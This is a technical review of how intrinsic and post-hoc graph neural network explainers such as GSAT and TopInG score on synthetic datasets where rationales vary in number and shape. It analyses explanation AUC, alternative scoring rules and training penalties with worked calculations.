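Miao and colleagues expected GSAT's advantage over other explainers to grow when the rationale was disconnected or varied in size. Xin and colleagues' results mostly contradict this. GSAT's lead over DIR shrinks from 33 points on HouseGrid to 28 under AND and 24 under OR. Its lead over GMT-lin grows from 13 to 17 points under AND, where the rationale is disconnected, but falls to 9 under OR, where it also varies in size.

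### Adding more copies of each motif

In BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd, n is the maximum number of copies of each motif. With n = 1, the dataset follows the same rule as BA-HouseOrGrid, so the last two columns of the table are effectively the results for n = 1 and n = 2.

Xin and colleagues also plot explanation AUC against n. They describe a drastic decline for two leading intrinsic explainers and a much more stable score for TopInG, and they repeat this on their project page. They tabulate scores only for n = 2, so a reader has to estimate the later declines from the plot.

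The tabulated scores show no general decline between n = 1 and n = 2. GSAT's score falls by 7.5 points on GIN but rises by 6.7 on CINpp, where its n = 2 score varies widely between seeds. TopInG's score on GIN barely changes. A curve for one backbone may therefore not hold for another. Where the score falls, the larger rationales at n = 2 may be partly responsible.

### High accuracy with poorer explanations

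Xin and colleagues report accuracy and explanation AUC on HouseOrGrid-2Rnd. For comparison, the table also includes GSAT's results on two datasets with one motif per class.

| Explainer | Backbone | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | GIN | BA-2Motifs | 100.00 | 98.74 |
| GSAT | GIN | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 47.45 | 74.49 |
| GSAT | GIN | HouseOrGrid-2Rnd | 95.25 | 76.02 |
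| GSAT | CINpp | HouseOrGrid-2Rnd | 100.00 | 75.98 |
| TopInG | GIN | HouseOrGrid-2Rnd | 91.35 | 88.74 |
| TopInG | CINpp | HouseOrGrid-2Rnd | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On CINpp, GSAT classified every test graph correctly with all five seeds, but it ranked about a quarter of the edge pairs in the wrong order. Its explanation AUC was about the same on Spurious-Motif, where its accuracy was below 50%. The more accurate method can also give worse explanations. On GIN, GSAT was about four points more accurate than TopInG, but its explanation AUC was almost 13 points lower.

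One reason is that a classifier does not need the whole rationale. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a dataset in which positive graphs contain a grid and the base contains no squares. A single square, with only four of the grid's 12 edges, is then enough to separate the classes. The bases in BA-HouseOrGrid probably contain squares, so one square would not be enough there, but another part of the motif might be. Graph size and the weak messages along low-scoring edges could also help the classifier.

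A user without annotated data therefore cannot rely on accuracy to detect a decline in explanation quality. Xin and colleagues do not report GSAT's accuracy on the other three house-and-grid datasets, so it is unclear how accuracy changes over the whole sequence. Bui and colleagues obtained at least 99.9% accuracy on all three with a plain GIN, which shows that GIN can learn these tasks.

### Post-hoc explainers that do well on two motifs

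The two-motif datasets are not harder for every explainer. In Xin and colleagues' tests, Mage, a post-hoc method from Bui and colleagues, scored above 99.9 on both of them but 79.81 on BA-2Motifs, where each graph has one motif. The next table compares these scores with Bui and colleagues' own results, which also include GradCAM, a post-hoc method based on the network's gradients.

| Explainer | Tested by | Backbone | BA-2Motifs | HouseGrid | HouseAndGrid | HouseOrGrid |
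|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | Xin and colleagues | GIN | 79.81 | 82.69 | 99.95 | 99.93 |
| Mage | Bui and colleagues | GIN | 94.2 | 94.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GradCAM | Bui and colleagues | GIN | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| PGExplainer | Xin and colleagues | GIN | 84.59 | 50.92 | 10.36 | 3.14 |
| PGExplainer | Bui and colleagues | GIN | 36.3 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| PGExplainer | Bui and colleagues | GCN | 49.8 | 43.4 | 69.9 | 54.1 |

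Bui and colleagues gave Mage the true number of motifs in each graph and the true number of nodes in them. Intrinsic explainers do not get this information, which is among the hardest to work out when the rationale varies. Xin and colleagues do not say whether they supplied the same information, but their nearly identical scores on the two-motif datasets suggest that they did.

GradCAM's result is harder to dismiss because the method computes its scores from the network's gradients, without needing to know the number or size of the motifs. On GIN it scored 99.7 under the OR rule, 16 points above GSAT. The two scores come from different trained networks, so they do not measure the explainers alone. But GradCAM's score does show that an ordinary GIN network can learn to use the planted motifs even when the rationale varies, and that a simple method can then locate them. The data therefore do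 not make GSAT's lower score inevitable. GradCAM is less reliable on GCN, another common backbone, where it scored 99.8 under OR but only 77.6 under AND and 48.5 on HouseGrid. Xin and colleagues did not include GradCAM in their comparison.

Mage's lower score on BA-2Motifs may come from how networks solve the task. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* notes that a network can learn the pattern of one class and predict the other when that pattern is absent. On BA-2Motifs, a network can classify every graph by detecting houses, but the annotation also marks the five-node cycles in the other class. An explainer that correctly showed the network ignoring these cycles would lose points. This problem does not arise under the OR rule, because a negative graph has no motif to annotate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Bui and colleagues obtained 94.2 for Mage on the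 same dataset.

PGExplainer's score of 3.14 under the OR rule is far below chance. It ranked the unannotated edge higher in almost 97% of pairs, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 96.86. It separated the motifs from the base but gave the high scores to the base. The standard deviation was 0.01, so this happened with every seed, and Bui and colleagues found the same on GIN. On GCN they found above-chance scores for both two-motif datasets, so the reversal depends on the backbone and is not simply a response to varied rationales. A user without annotated edges would not know that the scores needed reversing.

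### Figures carried over from earlier papers

Xin and colleagues evidently took some of their scores for the older datasets from earlier papers. Their averages and standard deviations for DIR on BA-2Motifs, Spurious-Motif and Mutag are identical to those of Miao and colleagues, who used ten seeds rather than five. Their GSAT results on BA-2Motifs and Spurious-Motif exactly match those of Chen and colleagues. Reusing published results is common, but it means that some of the comparisons between single-motif and two-motif data also compare results from different laboratories.

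In the MatchExplainer row, the figures for BA-2Motifs, Spurious-Motif and Mutag are those that Miao and colleagues reported for IB-Subgraph, an intrinsic explainer. The 86.06 on BA-2Motifs is therefore IB-Subgraph's score. MatchExplainer scored 76.5 on that dataset when Bui and colleagues tested it on GIN.

Two entries for CINpp also look doubtful. GSAT's 91.04 ± 6.59 on HouseGrid is identical to IB-Subgraph's result on Mutag. GMT-lin's 85.08 ± 3.85 on HouseAndGrid is identical to the result that Chen and colleagues reported for GMT-lin on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9 and a different backbone, PNA. Because both the average and the standard deviation match to two decimal places, transcription errors are more likely than coincidences. It would be unwise to rely on either entry until someone checks it against the original runs. GSAT's fall from AND to OR on CINpp does not depend on either entry.

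The starting point of the decline is also uncertain. *TopInG* lists 98.85 for GSAT on BA-2Motifs, and Miao and colleagues found 98.74. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which introduces another intrinsic explainer, reports a mean AUC of only 0.80 for GSAT on the same dataset over five seeds, with 100% accuracy. The rationale in this dataset does not vary, yet the gap of 19 points between laboratories is almost as large as the fall that Xin and colleagues measured. Different training settings or ways of computing the AUC may explain the gap. The fall within Xin and colleagues' experiments is more informative than any single score, provided that they treated the four house-and-grid datasets alike.

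### Limits of the comparison

The house-and-grid datasets have only two motifs, and the varied ones use a single rule, OR. None of them varies the rationale while holding the number of annotated edges constant, so they cannot show how much of the fall comes from variety alone.

The motifs also suit TopInG, the winning method. Houses and grids consist of short cycles, which TopInG uses in training and CINpp receives directly. On GIN, which doesn't receive cycles directly, TopInG's score falls by almost 11 points between HouseGrid and HouseOrGrid, while GSAT's falls by 15. On Mutag, whose annotated groups contain no cycles, TopInG on GIN scored 95.79, below GSAT's 99.38. A test with varied star-shaped or path-shaped motifs would show whether TopInG's advantage extends beyond cycles.

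Xin and colleagues built BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd to demonstrate the problem that their method, TopInG, addresses. Bui and colleagues introduced the AND and OR datasets, and their own method scored almost perfectly on them. Researchers naturally build tests for the problems they have in mind, but such tests are weaker evidence than data from someone with no method to promote.

The comparison also omits two strong competitors, GMT-sam and the version of GSAT that starts from a trained network. In their designers' own tests on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5 and GIN, both scored above 85, while TopInG scored 79.50 in the same setting. Xin and colleagues did include GMT-lin, but it may have done worse than it could. They report a score of 69.08 at b = 0.9, while Chen and colleagues obtained 80.57.

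No known study independently replicates the intrinsic explainers' results on HouseAndGrid, HouseOrGrid or the nRnd datasets. Bui and colleagues' tests support some of the post-hoc results but did not include GSAT, GMT or DIR. Anyone repeating the comparison should include GMT-sam, pretrained GSAT and GradCAM, and publish the score for every value of n on each backbone.

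## Scoring when more than one subgraph is a correct answer

In a BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd graph with two houses, an explainer that marks one complete house and nothing else has found a sufficient reason for the positive label but missed half of the annotated edges. Counting those missed edges as errors may explain part of the fall in GSAT's AUC.

Faber and colleagues warned about this problem, which they call redundant evidence, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their warning by saying that nobody should expect an explainer to find a whole motif if part of it is enough for a correct prediction. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) applies the point to graphs with several correct explanations, where a good explainer can look weak if its output is compared with only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues add that a trained network may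 use only one of several possible rationales, or a different one altogether.

Whether one house deserves full marks depends on what counts as a correct explanation, and there are several reasonable definitions.

### Minimal sufficient subgraphs and prime implicants

Azzolin and colleagues compare two definitions. Let g be a classifier, G a graph and R a subgraph of G. R is a minimal sufficient subgraph, which they call a "trivial explanation", if g(R) = g(G) and no smaller subgraph of G gives the same prediction. Size can be the number of nodes, edges or features, and in the examples below it is the number of edges.

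R is a prime implicant explanation if the prediction stays the same no matter which other parts of G are added to R, and if no smaller part of R has this property. The first condition is stricter than sufficiency because it requires the same prediction for every subgraph of G that contains R. The second is looser than minimality because it compares R only with its own parts, not with other subgraphs of G.

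Suppose a graph contains one house and one grid, its base contains neither by chance, and the network follows the OR rule exactly. The house and the grid are both sufficient, but only the house is minimal, because it has six edges and the grid has 12. Both are prime implicants, because removing any edge from either one destroys it.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an existential rule, which has the form "there are nodes such that ...", makes a graph positive, every minimal sufficient subgraph is also a prime implicant. The OR rule is existential, since it requires five nodes joined as a house or nine joined as a grid. The proof relies on the fact that adding the rest of the graph leaves the nodes that satisfy the rule in place.

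If explanations are sets of edges, that step works only if the rule doesn't require any edge to be absent. Suppose the rule is "there are three nodes joined by exactly two edges", and the graph consists of a triangle and a separate path of three nodes. Two edges of the triangle are a minimal sufficient subgraph, but adding the triangle's third edge changes the prediction, so the two edges are not a prime implicant. The house and grid rules avoid this problem if a motif still counts when there are extra edges between its nodes.

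Prime implicants can reveal more about a network than minimal sufficient subgraphs can. For example, one network might detect only houses, while another detects houses or grids. Any graph that both classify as positive contains a house, so the minimal sufficient subgraphs are houses for both networks. If the graph also contains a grid, the grid is a prime implicant only for the second network. Azzolin and colleagues prove the general point with a different pair of rules, "has an edge" and "has no isolated node". A tester who sees only minimal sufficient subgraphs therefore needs to include graphs with grids but no houses to learn whether a network recognises grids.

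Finding a network's prime implicants is intractable in general, because it involves checking the network's output on all possible subgraphs. In synthetic data, the designer can at least list the prime implicants of the true rule, which are the planted motifs and any accidental copies of them.

### What common training objectives reward

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that several common training objectives favour minimal sufficient subgraphs. Their theorem covers GISST, which penalises the average edge score, and GSAT, LRI and GMT, which penalise information. It makes three assumptions:

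- The classifier alone gives the true label for every graph, including every subgraph that it might receive.
- The explainer as a whole, extractor and classifier together, is always right.
- The extractor is hard, meaning that each edge gets one of two scores. These are 1 and 0 for GISST, and 1 and the preset value r for the others.

Under these assumptions, the prediction loss is at its minimum, so the total loss varies only with the penalty. The penalty is proportional to the share of edges selected for GISST, and to the number of selected edges times ln(1/r) for the others. The total loss is lowest exactly when the extractor selects a minimal sufficient subgraph in every graph.

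Xin and colleagues used a final value of r = 0.7 for GSAT. At that value, the penalty before weighting is 6 × ln(1/0.7) ≈ 2.1 for selecting one house and about 6.4 for selecting a house and a grid. An extractor that selected every annotated edge would therefore incur three times the penalty for the same prediction, even though it would get full marks when scored against the annotation.

Real explainers meet none of the three assumptions exactly. GSAT's scores are not confined to two values, a classifier trained on finite data can misclassify subgraphs, and training may not reach the best possible solution, which is what the theorem describes. The theorem also does not cover DIR, whose objective does not involve minimality.

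TopInG also has a guarantee, but it does not cover most of the varied data. Xin and colleagues prove that the annotated subgraph is the unique optimum of their loss if it has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and if every smaller part of it loses information about the label. Under the OR rule, the second condition fails whenever a graph contains more than one motif. In BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd it holds only for graphs with a single house or a single grid, which are 2 of the 3n types of positive graph, or two thirds of the positive graphs for n = 1 and a sixth for n = 4. TopInG had a perfect AUC on the CINpp backbone for n = 2, so it ranked all the motifs above the base, including motifs that the label did not need.

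### Sufficiency and necessity

A third definition is based on changing the graph. Azzolin and colleagues measure the degree of sufficiency by changing the part outside R and the degree of necessity by changing R itself. If p is the probability that a random change outside R alters the predicted label, and q is the same probability for a random change to R, then

Suf(R) = exp(−p) and Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−q).

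The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is zero if either is zero. Sufficiency ranges from about 0.37 to 1. Necessity ranges from 0 to about 0.63, although the accompanying text gives its maximum as 1. Scores from this formula are therefore not comparable with those from a version that rescales necessity.

Maximal sufficiency requires R to contain a prime implicant. Non-zero necessity requires R to overlap every prime implicant in the graph. The proposition mentions only prime implicants inside R, but its proof concerns those in the whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues use the rule "has an edge" to show that a minimal sufficient subgraph can score zero on both necessity and faithfulness. In a graph with several edges, any single edge is minimal and sufficient, but deleting it leaves the others, so the label never changes.

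One house out of two has the same problem. The following values are an illustration worked out for a network that follows the OR rule, with random changes that delete each eligible edge with probability 1/2:

| Marked edges | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete house | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both houses | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| One edge from each house | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

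The first row scores better than the second on the training objective but worse on faithfulness. Two isolated edges even score higher on faithfulness than a complete house, because deleting both edges can change the label.

Necessity also depends on how many edges the test deletes. If each change removed only one edge, at least one house would always survive, so even an explanation that marked both houses would have zero necessity. When applying this measure to varied rationales, testers should allow changes that can break every motif at once and state how many edges each change removes.

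### How marking one motif lowers the AUC

No published paper reports the figures in this part. They are a calculation from Xin and colleagues' recipe for BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd.

Consider a hard explainer that scores every edge 1 or 0. Let ρ be its recall, the share of annotated edges that it marks, and suppose that it marks no unannotated edges. A random annotated edge has score 1 with probability ρ and then beats every unannotated edge. Otherwise it has score 0 and ties with them, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore

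ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

Suppose the explainer marks exactly one complete motif in each positive graph, and chooses a house if the graph contains both shapes. Its recall is 1/i in a graph with i houses or with i grids. In a graph with i of each, it marks six of the 18i annotated edges, so its recall is 1/(3i).

For n = 2, the six equally common types of positive graph have recalls of 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/6. The average recall is 0.583, which gives a mean AUC of 0.792. The explanation for each type is sufficient and as small as possible.

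The result changes if the evaluator pools the edges of all graphs before computing the AUC. With one graph of each type, the explainer marks 6 + 12 + 6 + 6 + 12 + 6 = 48 of the 108 annotated edges, which gives a pooled recall of 0.444 and a pooled AUC of 0.722. Pooling gives more weight to graphs with many motifs, where a single motif is a smaller share of the annotation. Adding negative graphs would not change the pooled AUC as long as the explainer marked nothing in them.

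| n | Mean recall | Mean AUC per graph | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.792 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.703 | 0.633 |
| 6 | 0.318 | 0.659 | 0.595 |

The scoring alone could thus produce a steep decline. Mean AUC falls by 19 points (out of 100) between n = 1 and n = 4, even though the explainer finds a correct and complete motif every time.

### Why identical copies get equal scores

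One objection is that the explainers in these tests cannot score one of two identical houses above the other when their surroundings are also identical. An edge's score depends only on the surroundings of its two end nodes, so corresponding edges in the two houses must get equal scores.

In practice two houses join the base at different places, so their surroundings differ a little. This has a limited effect in Xin and colleagues' GIN, which uses two rounds of message passing. Suppose that all nodes start with the same features and that a single edge connects the same node of each copy to the base. After two rounds, only that node's vector depends on the base, through the number of edges at the base node it joins. At least three of a house's six edges and eight of a grid's 12 do not touch the joining node, so they get exactly the same scores in every copy.

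GSAT's random sampling does not remove this restriction. One training pass may keep one house and drop the other, but the probabilities that users rank afterwards are still equal. If a graph contains indistinguishable copies, such an extractor therefore cannot reach the optimum in Azzolin and colleagues' theorem. Node features could make the copies distinguishable. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave their synthetic graphs features that encode each node's position in the whole graph.

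An extractor can, however, prefer houses to grids, because the two shapes have different surroundings at every node or within a step or two. If it marks every motif in graphs with one shape and only the houses in mixed graphs, its recall is 1 for house-only graphs, 1 for grid-only graphs and 1/3 for mixed graphs, whatever the number of copies. The mean AUC is 0.889 and the pooled AUC is 0.833 for every n. This pattern would explain a loss at n = 1 but not a further decline as n grows.

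Even this pattern is hard for a message-passing extractor to produce. After two rounds of message passing, a grid edge's score usually cannot depend on whether the graph also contains a house elsewhere. The grid then gets the same scores in a mixed graph as it would alone, so a fixed threshold marks it in both or in neither. An extractor that ignored grids everywhere would have a mean AUC of 0.722 for every n, but it would hide the motif in one sixth of all graphs. A classifier limited to the marked edges would then reach at most about 83% accuracy, well below GSAT's 95.25% on GIN at n = 2. GSAT's classifier is not strictly limited to the marked edges, because low-scoring edges still carry some information.

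Keeping only the top-scoring edges of each graph can produce the pattern. Suppose that house edges score 0.9, grid edges 0.6 and base edges 0.1. The AUC of these scores is 1 in every graph, because every annotated edge outranks every base edge. If the explainer keeps only the top six edges of a graph with one house and one grid, it outputs the house alone, and the AUC of that output is 0.667. A mild preference for one shape can therefore lower the AUC by a third when the evaluator uses the selected subgraph instead of the raw scores.

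When a graph contains two identical houses, top-six selection tends to take the best-scoring edges from both and may return two incomplete houses instead of one complete one. That output has as many edges as a minimal sufficient subgraph but is not sufficient.

### Testing the explanations for GSAT's score

On GIN, GSAT scored 83.56 on BA-HouseOrGrid and 76.02 on the version with n = 2. The first score is close to 83.3, the pooled prediction for n = 1, but both patterns give that prediction because there is only one copy of each motif. For n = 2, GSAT's score lies between the one-motif predictions of 72.2 and 79.2. Xin and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the edges.

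Many other errors would produce the same score. If a hard explainer also marks a share φ of the unannotated edges, its AUC becomes (1 + ρ − φ)/2. An AUC of 0.76 could mean that it marked 52% of the annotated edges and no unannotated ones, or that it marked every annotated edge and 48% of the unannotated ones. The first output might contain a complete motif in every graph, while the second would be almost useless to a reader.

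GSAT's AUC on CINpp rises between n = 1 and n = 2, which also counts against a simple scoring explanation. The AUC would fall under the one-motif pattern and stay the same under the one-shape pattern.

Results are just as mixed for SubgraphX, a post-hoc explainer that does look for a single motif. Bui and colleagues tested it on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph has one motif, and on BA-HouseOrGrid. From the first dataset to the second, its AUC fell from 83.9 to 76.7 on GIN but rose from 70.0 to 77.9 on GCN. Marking one motif may have lowered its AUC on BA-HouseOrGrid, but the choice of backbone mattered at least as much.

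Recall for each type of motif would separate the possibilities. The tester would choose one threshold for all graphs, for example the score that 5% of unannotated validation edges exceed, and then compute the recall of house edges and grid edges separately. The table shows what three kinds of explainer would produce at n = 2:

| Graph | One motif per graph | All motifs of one shape | Half of every motif |
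|---|---|---|---|
| 2 houses | houses 1/2 | houses 1 | houses 1/2 |
| 2 grids | grids 1/2 | grids 1 | grids 1/2 |
| 1 house and 1 grid | house 1, grid 0 | house 1, grid 0 | house 1/2, grid 1/2 |
| 2 houses and 2 grids | houses 1/2, grids 0 | houses 1, grids 0 | houses 1/2, grids 1/2 |

The first two explainers differ on graphs with two copies, and the third differs from both on graphs with one house and one grid. The tester should also compute recall for each copy, since a recall of 1/2 over two houses could mean one complete house or half of each. If the equal-score argument applies, the copies should have nearly the same recall, and large differences would suggest that their surroundings have an influence.

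### Scoring rules for several correct answers

The usual explanation AUC compares the explainer's edges with the union of all motifs, so it penalises an explainer for omitting redundant motifs. Bui and colleagues report node-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for single-motif datasets. F1 would impose the same penalty if it were computed against the union.

Agarwal and colleagues instead compare an explanation with each acceptable answer and keep the best score. They score each comparison with the Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), which divides the number of correctly marked elements by the number that appear in the explanation, the answer or both. The evaluator chooses which answers to list as acceptable, and this choice can change the score greatly. If the list contains each house only as a separate answer, an explainer that marks one house scores 1, but one that marks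 both scores 6/12 = 0.5. To avoid penalising an explainer for marking both, the evaluator can list every non-empty combination of complete motifs. A graph with k motifs has 2^k − 1 such combinations, which is 15 for two houses and two grids.

Adjusted mutual information treats the explanation as a grouping of nodes. It measures how much information the explainer's groups give about the true ones, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Bui and colleagues use it for datasets with several motifs. When an explainer does not identify separate motifs, they count each connected piece of its explanation as one. In their tests on BA-HouseAndGrid with GIN, GradCAM and Mage had almost the same AUC, but adjusted mutual information was 0.825 for GradCAM and 0.998 for Mage. GradCAM ranked the right edges highly but was worse at dividing the motifs into separate groups.

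The next table applies these rules to a graph with two houses and 20 base nodes. The values are again calculated. The third explanation marks only the triangle at the top of each house, so it contains no complete motif. For adjusted mutual information, all unmarked nodes form one group, and the score is normalized by the average entropy of the two groupings.

| Marked edges | Union AUC | Node F1 | Best match to a single house | Best match to any complete motifs | Adjusted mutual information |
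|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One house | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Both houses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both triangles | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUC does not distinguish one complete house from two triangles. F1 is higher for the triangles because they cover six of the ten annotated nodes and the house covers five, even though only the house is enough for the positive label. Adjusted mutual information ranks one house, two triangles and both houses more sensibly, but it still lowers the score by a third for leaving out a redundant house. Only the best match to any complete motifs gives a full score to both correct answers, but it does not show which explainer found more of the motifs. Reporting it with the recall of the union would show how well an explanation matches a correct answer and how much of the motifs it covers.

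A fixed limit on the explanation's size can undermine any of these rules. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes, features or edges in their experiments. In a graph with two houses, two grids, 28 base edges and four connecting edges, that is 17 of 68 edges. The union has 36 edges, so an explanation's match with it cannot exceed 17/36 = 0.47. Bui and colleagues set the limit to the true number of motif nodes. An explainer that has found one of two houses can then mark five more nodes, and if it uses them all, it must mark the second house or add irrelevant nodes.

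*GNNInterpreter* avoids annotations by checking whether the network gives its explanation a high probability for the intended class. It generates typical graphs for a whole class instead of explaining individual graphs, but the same check would work on a selected subgraph. A subgraph with one house and a subgraph with two could then both score well. However, the check measures only whether the explanation is enough for the network, so an explanation that exposed a shortcut would score equally well.

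A designer can also choose a labelling rule that makes every motif matter. In Agarwal and colleagues' generator ShapeGGen, a node's label is the number of motifs that touch its immediate neighbourhood, minus one. Leaving out one of those motifs would change the count, so the right annotation is the union of them all. This rule suits tests of whether an explainer can find a varying number of motifs. It does not cover cases such as the aromatic ring and the sulfonamide group, where either structure is enough. For those, the evaluator still has to decide which answers to accept.

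## Causes of the fall in how explainers are trained

Scoring rules probably explain only part of the fall. GSAT's explanation AUC on BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd was 76.02 with the GIN backbone. Xin and colleagues replaced GSAT's training penalty with another, kept the data, backbone and scoring the same, and obtained 85.28. Four features of training could be responsible: an assumption that every graph in a class has the same rationale, a size setting that suits only some graphs, a penalty that favours uninformative scores, and a poor approximation in how the classifier uses the scores.

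### The assumption of a fixed rationale

According to Xin and colleagues, some intrinsic explainers even assume a one-to-one correspondence between rationales and predictions. Miao and colleagues make this assumption in a theorem about GSAT. They prove that the rationale is the optimal selection under their information objective if the label is an invertible function of the rationale, apart from independent noise. Under this condition, the label also determines the rationale, so each label has exactly one rationale. The condition fails if either a house or a grid can produce the same label.

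The condition matters because the objective favours selections that vary little. If the selection S determines the label Y and involves no randomness, the objective I(S; Y) − β I(S; G) equals H(Y) − β H(S), where H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how much something varies across the dataset. The table gives calculated values for BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd, where H(Y) is one bit. The calculation treats subgraphs of the same shape as identical and assumes that the extractor selects nothing in negative graphs.

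| Selection in positive graphs | H(S) | Objective at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All planted motifs | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| One motif, a house if there is one | 1.46 | 0.71 |
| One square | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Houses and grids both contain squares, so if the base graphs had no squares, the best selection would be a single square. When the base graphs contain squares, a square doesn't determine the label, but selecting one motif is still better than selecting all the motifs.

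However, GSAT does not train on this objective directly. It replaces I(S; G) with a sum of penalties for individual edges, which does not depend on how many different shapes the extractor selects. The assumption is therefore in the theorem, not the training loss. GSAT's success in finding two or three houses is weak evidence against this criticism, because in that test two houses always mean one class and three the other. Its good result on MNIST-75sp is better evidence, since people write the same digit in different ways.

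In DIR, "invariant" has another meaning. Wu and colleagues require that the rest of the graph give no further information about the label once the rationale is known, so houses and grids can share a label. But DIR's guarantee of recovering the rationale needs a uniqueness condition, which may fail when a graph contains two motifs and either is enough to determine the label. GMT uses GSAT's information penalty, but Chen and colleagues explicitly allow the rationale to vary. In their model of the data, a hidden variable sets the rationale's number of nodes and the probability of edges between them.

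The criticism therefore applies more to GSAT's theorem than to the training of any of the three methods. To test whether variety in the rationale itself harms explainers, one could train one explainer on negative graphs and graphs with houses, and another on the same graphs plus graphs with grids. If the second explainer ranks house edges worse than the first, the added variety is the likely cause.

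### One size setting for rationales of different sizes

DIR makes a restrictive assumption about the size of the rationale, because it selects the same share of edges in every graph. If the base graph has 40 edges, one house makes up 6 of 46 edges, or 13%, while four houses and four grids make up 72 of 112, or 64%. These counts ignore the edges that connect motifs to the base graph. The next table shows what happens if DIR keeps 40% of the edges, the example value that Wu and colleagues give.

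| Motifs | Annotated share | Edges kept | Annotated edges kept, at best | Base edges kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 house | 13% | 18 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| 1 grid | 23% | 21 | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| 2 houses and 2 grids | 47% | 30 | 30 of 36 | 0 |
| 4 houses and 4 grids | 64% | 45 | 45 of 72 | 0 |

In the smallest graph, two thirds of the edges the classifier receives are irrelevant, and it may learn to use shortcuts in them. Passing only 13% of each graph's edges to the classifier would solve this, but in the largest graph it would then receive at most 15 of the 72 annotated edges. Those 15 could still include a complete grid, so the prediction might not get worse.

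The fixed share is unlikely to be DIR's main problem, though. Explanation AUC uses the raw edge scores, so a badly chosen share can lower it only through its effect on training. DIR also scored just 65.50 on BA-HouseGrid, where each class has one motif shape.

GMT-sam can also use a fixed share when it retrains its classifier. Chen and colleagues tried setting a fixed percentage of the highest edge scores to 1, or of the lowest to 0, and chose among these and other variants by validation performance. The extractor is already frozen by then, so this can change the predictions but not the ranking of the edges.

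Size penalties cause a milder version of the same problem. Tai and colleagues treat such a penalty as a budget for the total edge score. They tested this on BA-2Motifs with SMGNN, an intrinsic explainer that penalises the mean edge score. With a weak penalty, accuracy was about 95% to 97%. It fell to about 93% at a weight of 0.5 and to 81% at a weight of 1. The scores of the annotated edges were also no longer stable and depended more on the scores of neighbouring edges.

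When rationales vary, the same penalty weight can penalize one graph lightly and another heavily. If motif edges score 1 and base edges 0, SMGNN's penalty is 0.13β for the graph with one house and 0.64β for the graph with eight motifs. Tai and colleagues did not test varied rationales, but a simple check would be to reduce the weight and see whether recall improves mainly in the graphs with the most motifs. For DIR, the equivalent check is to supply each graph's true share.

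### GSAT's penalty for each edge

GSAT has no fixed share, but its penalty also depends on how much of the graph the rationale occupies. The penalty compares the extractor's probability p of keeping an edge with a preset probability r, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. With probability p the edge stays, and the log ratio is ln(p/r). With probability 1 − p it goes, and the log ratio is ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). The penalty for the edge is therefore

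D(p) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

When p = r, both logarithms are zero, and so is the penalty. When p = 1, the second term vanishes and ln(1/r) remains. At r = 0.7, the penalty in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) is:

| Edge score p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

GSAT tends to score an irrelevant edge near 0.7 rather than 0, because lowering the score further increases the training loss. The edge therefore still carries messages at 70% strength. This may explain why GSAT classifies varied graphs so accurately but ranks their edges badly.

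Miao and colleagues set the weight β to 1/|E|, which makes the total penalty an average over the graph's |E| edges. If the extractor scores every motif edge 1 and every base edge 0.7, the weighted penalty is 0.05 nats for the graph with one house and 0.23 for the graph with eight motifs. In the second graph, lowering every motif edge's score to 0.7 would reduce the total loss as long as the classifier still gave the true label a probability above about 0.8.

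These figures follow the published formula. Chen and colleagues note that GSAT's code differs slightly from this formula, but they found the two versions performed about equally well.

### When all the scores collapse to r

If every edge scores exactly r, GSAT's penalty is zero and its explanation AUC is 0.5. Chen and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and training can converge to it if the classifier does well enough on graphs that have lost 30% of their edges at random.

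When a graph has more copies of a motif, at least one copy is more likely to stay complete after sampling. At r = 0.7, a house keeps all six edges with probability 0.7⁶, or 12%. With four houses, the chance that at least one stays complete is 39%. Training therefore puts less pressure on the extractor to raise its scores in the graphs with the most annotated edges. Drawing several samples has a similar effect. Over ten samples, a single house stays complete at least once with probability 71%. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning that sampling more subgraphs makes collapse more likely, especially when the task is very easy or very hard.

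Xin and colleagues suggest that collapse explains GSAT's weak results on the more expressive backbone CINpp. They argue that CINpp's separate learned functions for each layer and type of structure make a zero penalty easier to reach. But an extractor on any backbone can give all edges the same score, since its last layer can ignore its input. The effect on the classifier seems more important, because CINpp receives triangles and squares directly and may recognise a damaged motif from the pieces that survive. Random deletions would then do little harm to the prediction, and the extractor would learn little about which edges matter.

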